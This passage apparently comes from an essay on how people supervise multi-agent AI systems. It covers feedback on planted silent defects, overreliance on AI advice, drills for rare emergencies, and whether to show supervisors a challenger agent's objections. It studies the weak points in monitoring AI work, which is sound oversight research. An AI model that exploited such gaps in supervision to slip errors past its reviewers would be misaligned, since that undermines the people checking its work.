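Feedback on planted errors may help people catch more of them. Halfway through the programming study, participants learned which of their solutions had failed. In the second half they fixed 51% of the silent defects, up from 28% in the first. They didn't check more often, but they recognised the defect more often. Practice could also explain the improvement, since the study had no comparison group without feedback. Participants' confidence stayed about the same after the feedback.

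Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that reviewers write down their own view before seeing the system's. They cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in which similar interventions reduced overreliance on AI advice. However, people may like such systems less, and advice on a single decision is much easier to judge than the work of several agents.

Handling ordinary cases by hand keeps ordinary skills fresh but does little to prepare the supervisor for rare emergencies. If the water is contaminated on one day in 1,000 and the supervisor works without the system on one day in ten, the supervisor will face contamination unaided about once in 27 years. The supervisor would therefore also need drills with invented cases. Unaided work can also help check the coordinator's assessment. If the supervisor reaches a conclusion from the specialists' findings before reading that assessment,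 any difference between them is worth investigating.

### Should the supervisor read the challenger's objections?

None of these studies compared supervisors who saw a challenger's objections with supervisors who didn't. The indirect evidence points both ways.

The best argument for showing people objections comes from the programming study. People who checked a risk specific to the task fixed the defect in 26 of 40 cases, or 65%. The rest fixed it in 2 of 31. A good objection names a specific risk, which is what those 31 cases lacked. If objections had raised the success rate in those cases to 65%, people would have fixed about 46 of the 71 defects instead of 28. This estimate is optimistic, because people who thought of the right risk themselves were probably better programmers, and a real challenger would sometimes name the wrong risk. In five of the 40 cases, people had pursued a plausible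 risk that was unrelated to the defect.

In the same study, when a test failed visibly, a comment explained the problem, and people readily found the fault. That comment resembled a challenger's objection, but it was always right, and the failed test blocked people from finishing. A challenger's objections are often wrong, and a supervisor can usually approve the assessment without answering them. At least one senior in Lee and colleagues' experiments came to ignore the AI's objections. Córdova and colleagues' trial doesn't settle whether objections help either, because it didn't test them separately from summaries.

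Objections also take time to read, and the people in Tang and colleagues' study were already struggling to follow two panels. A third panel listing objections could easily make that worse. An empty list might also do harm, because developers who treat passing tests as proof would probably treat "no objections" the same way, even if the challenger's searches had all failed.

Showing the supervisor one objection in full, the one most likely to change the decision, seems a reasonable compromise. The objection should come with a check that would settle it, such as calling the contractors about the 02:14 login. The other objections can go behind a link, next to the challenger's record of its searches.
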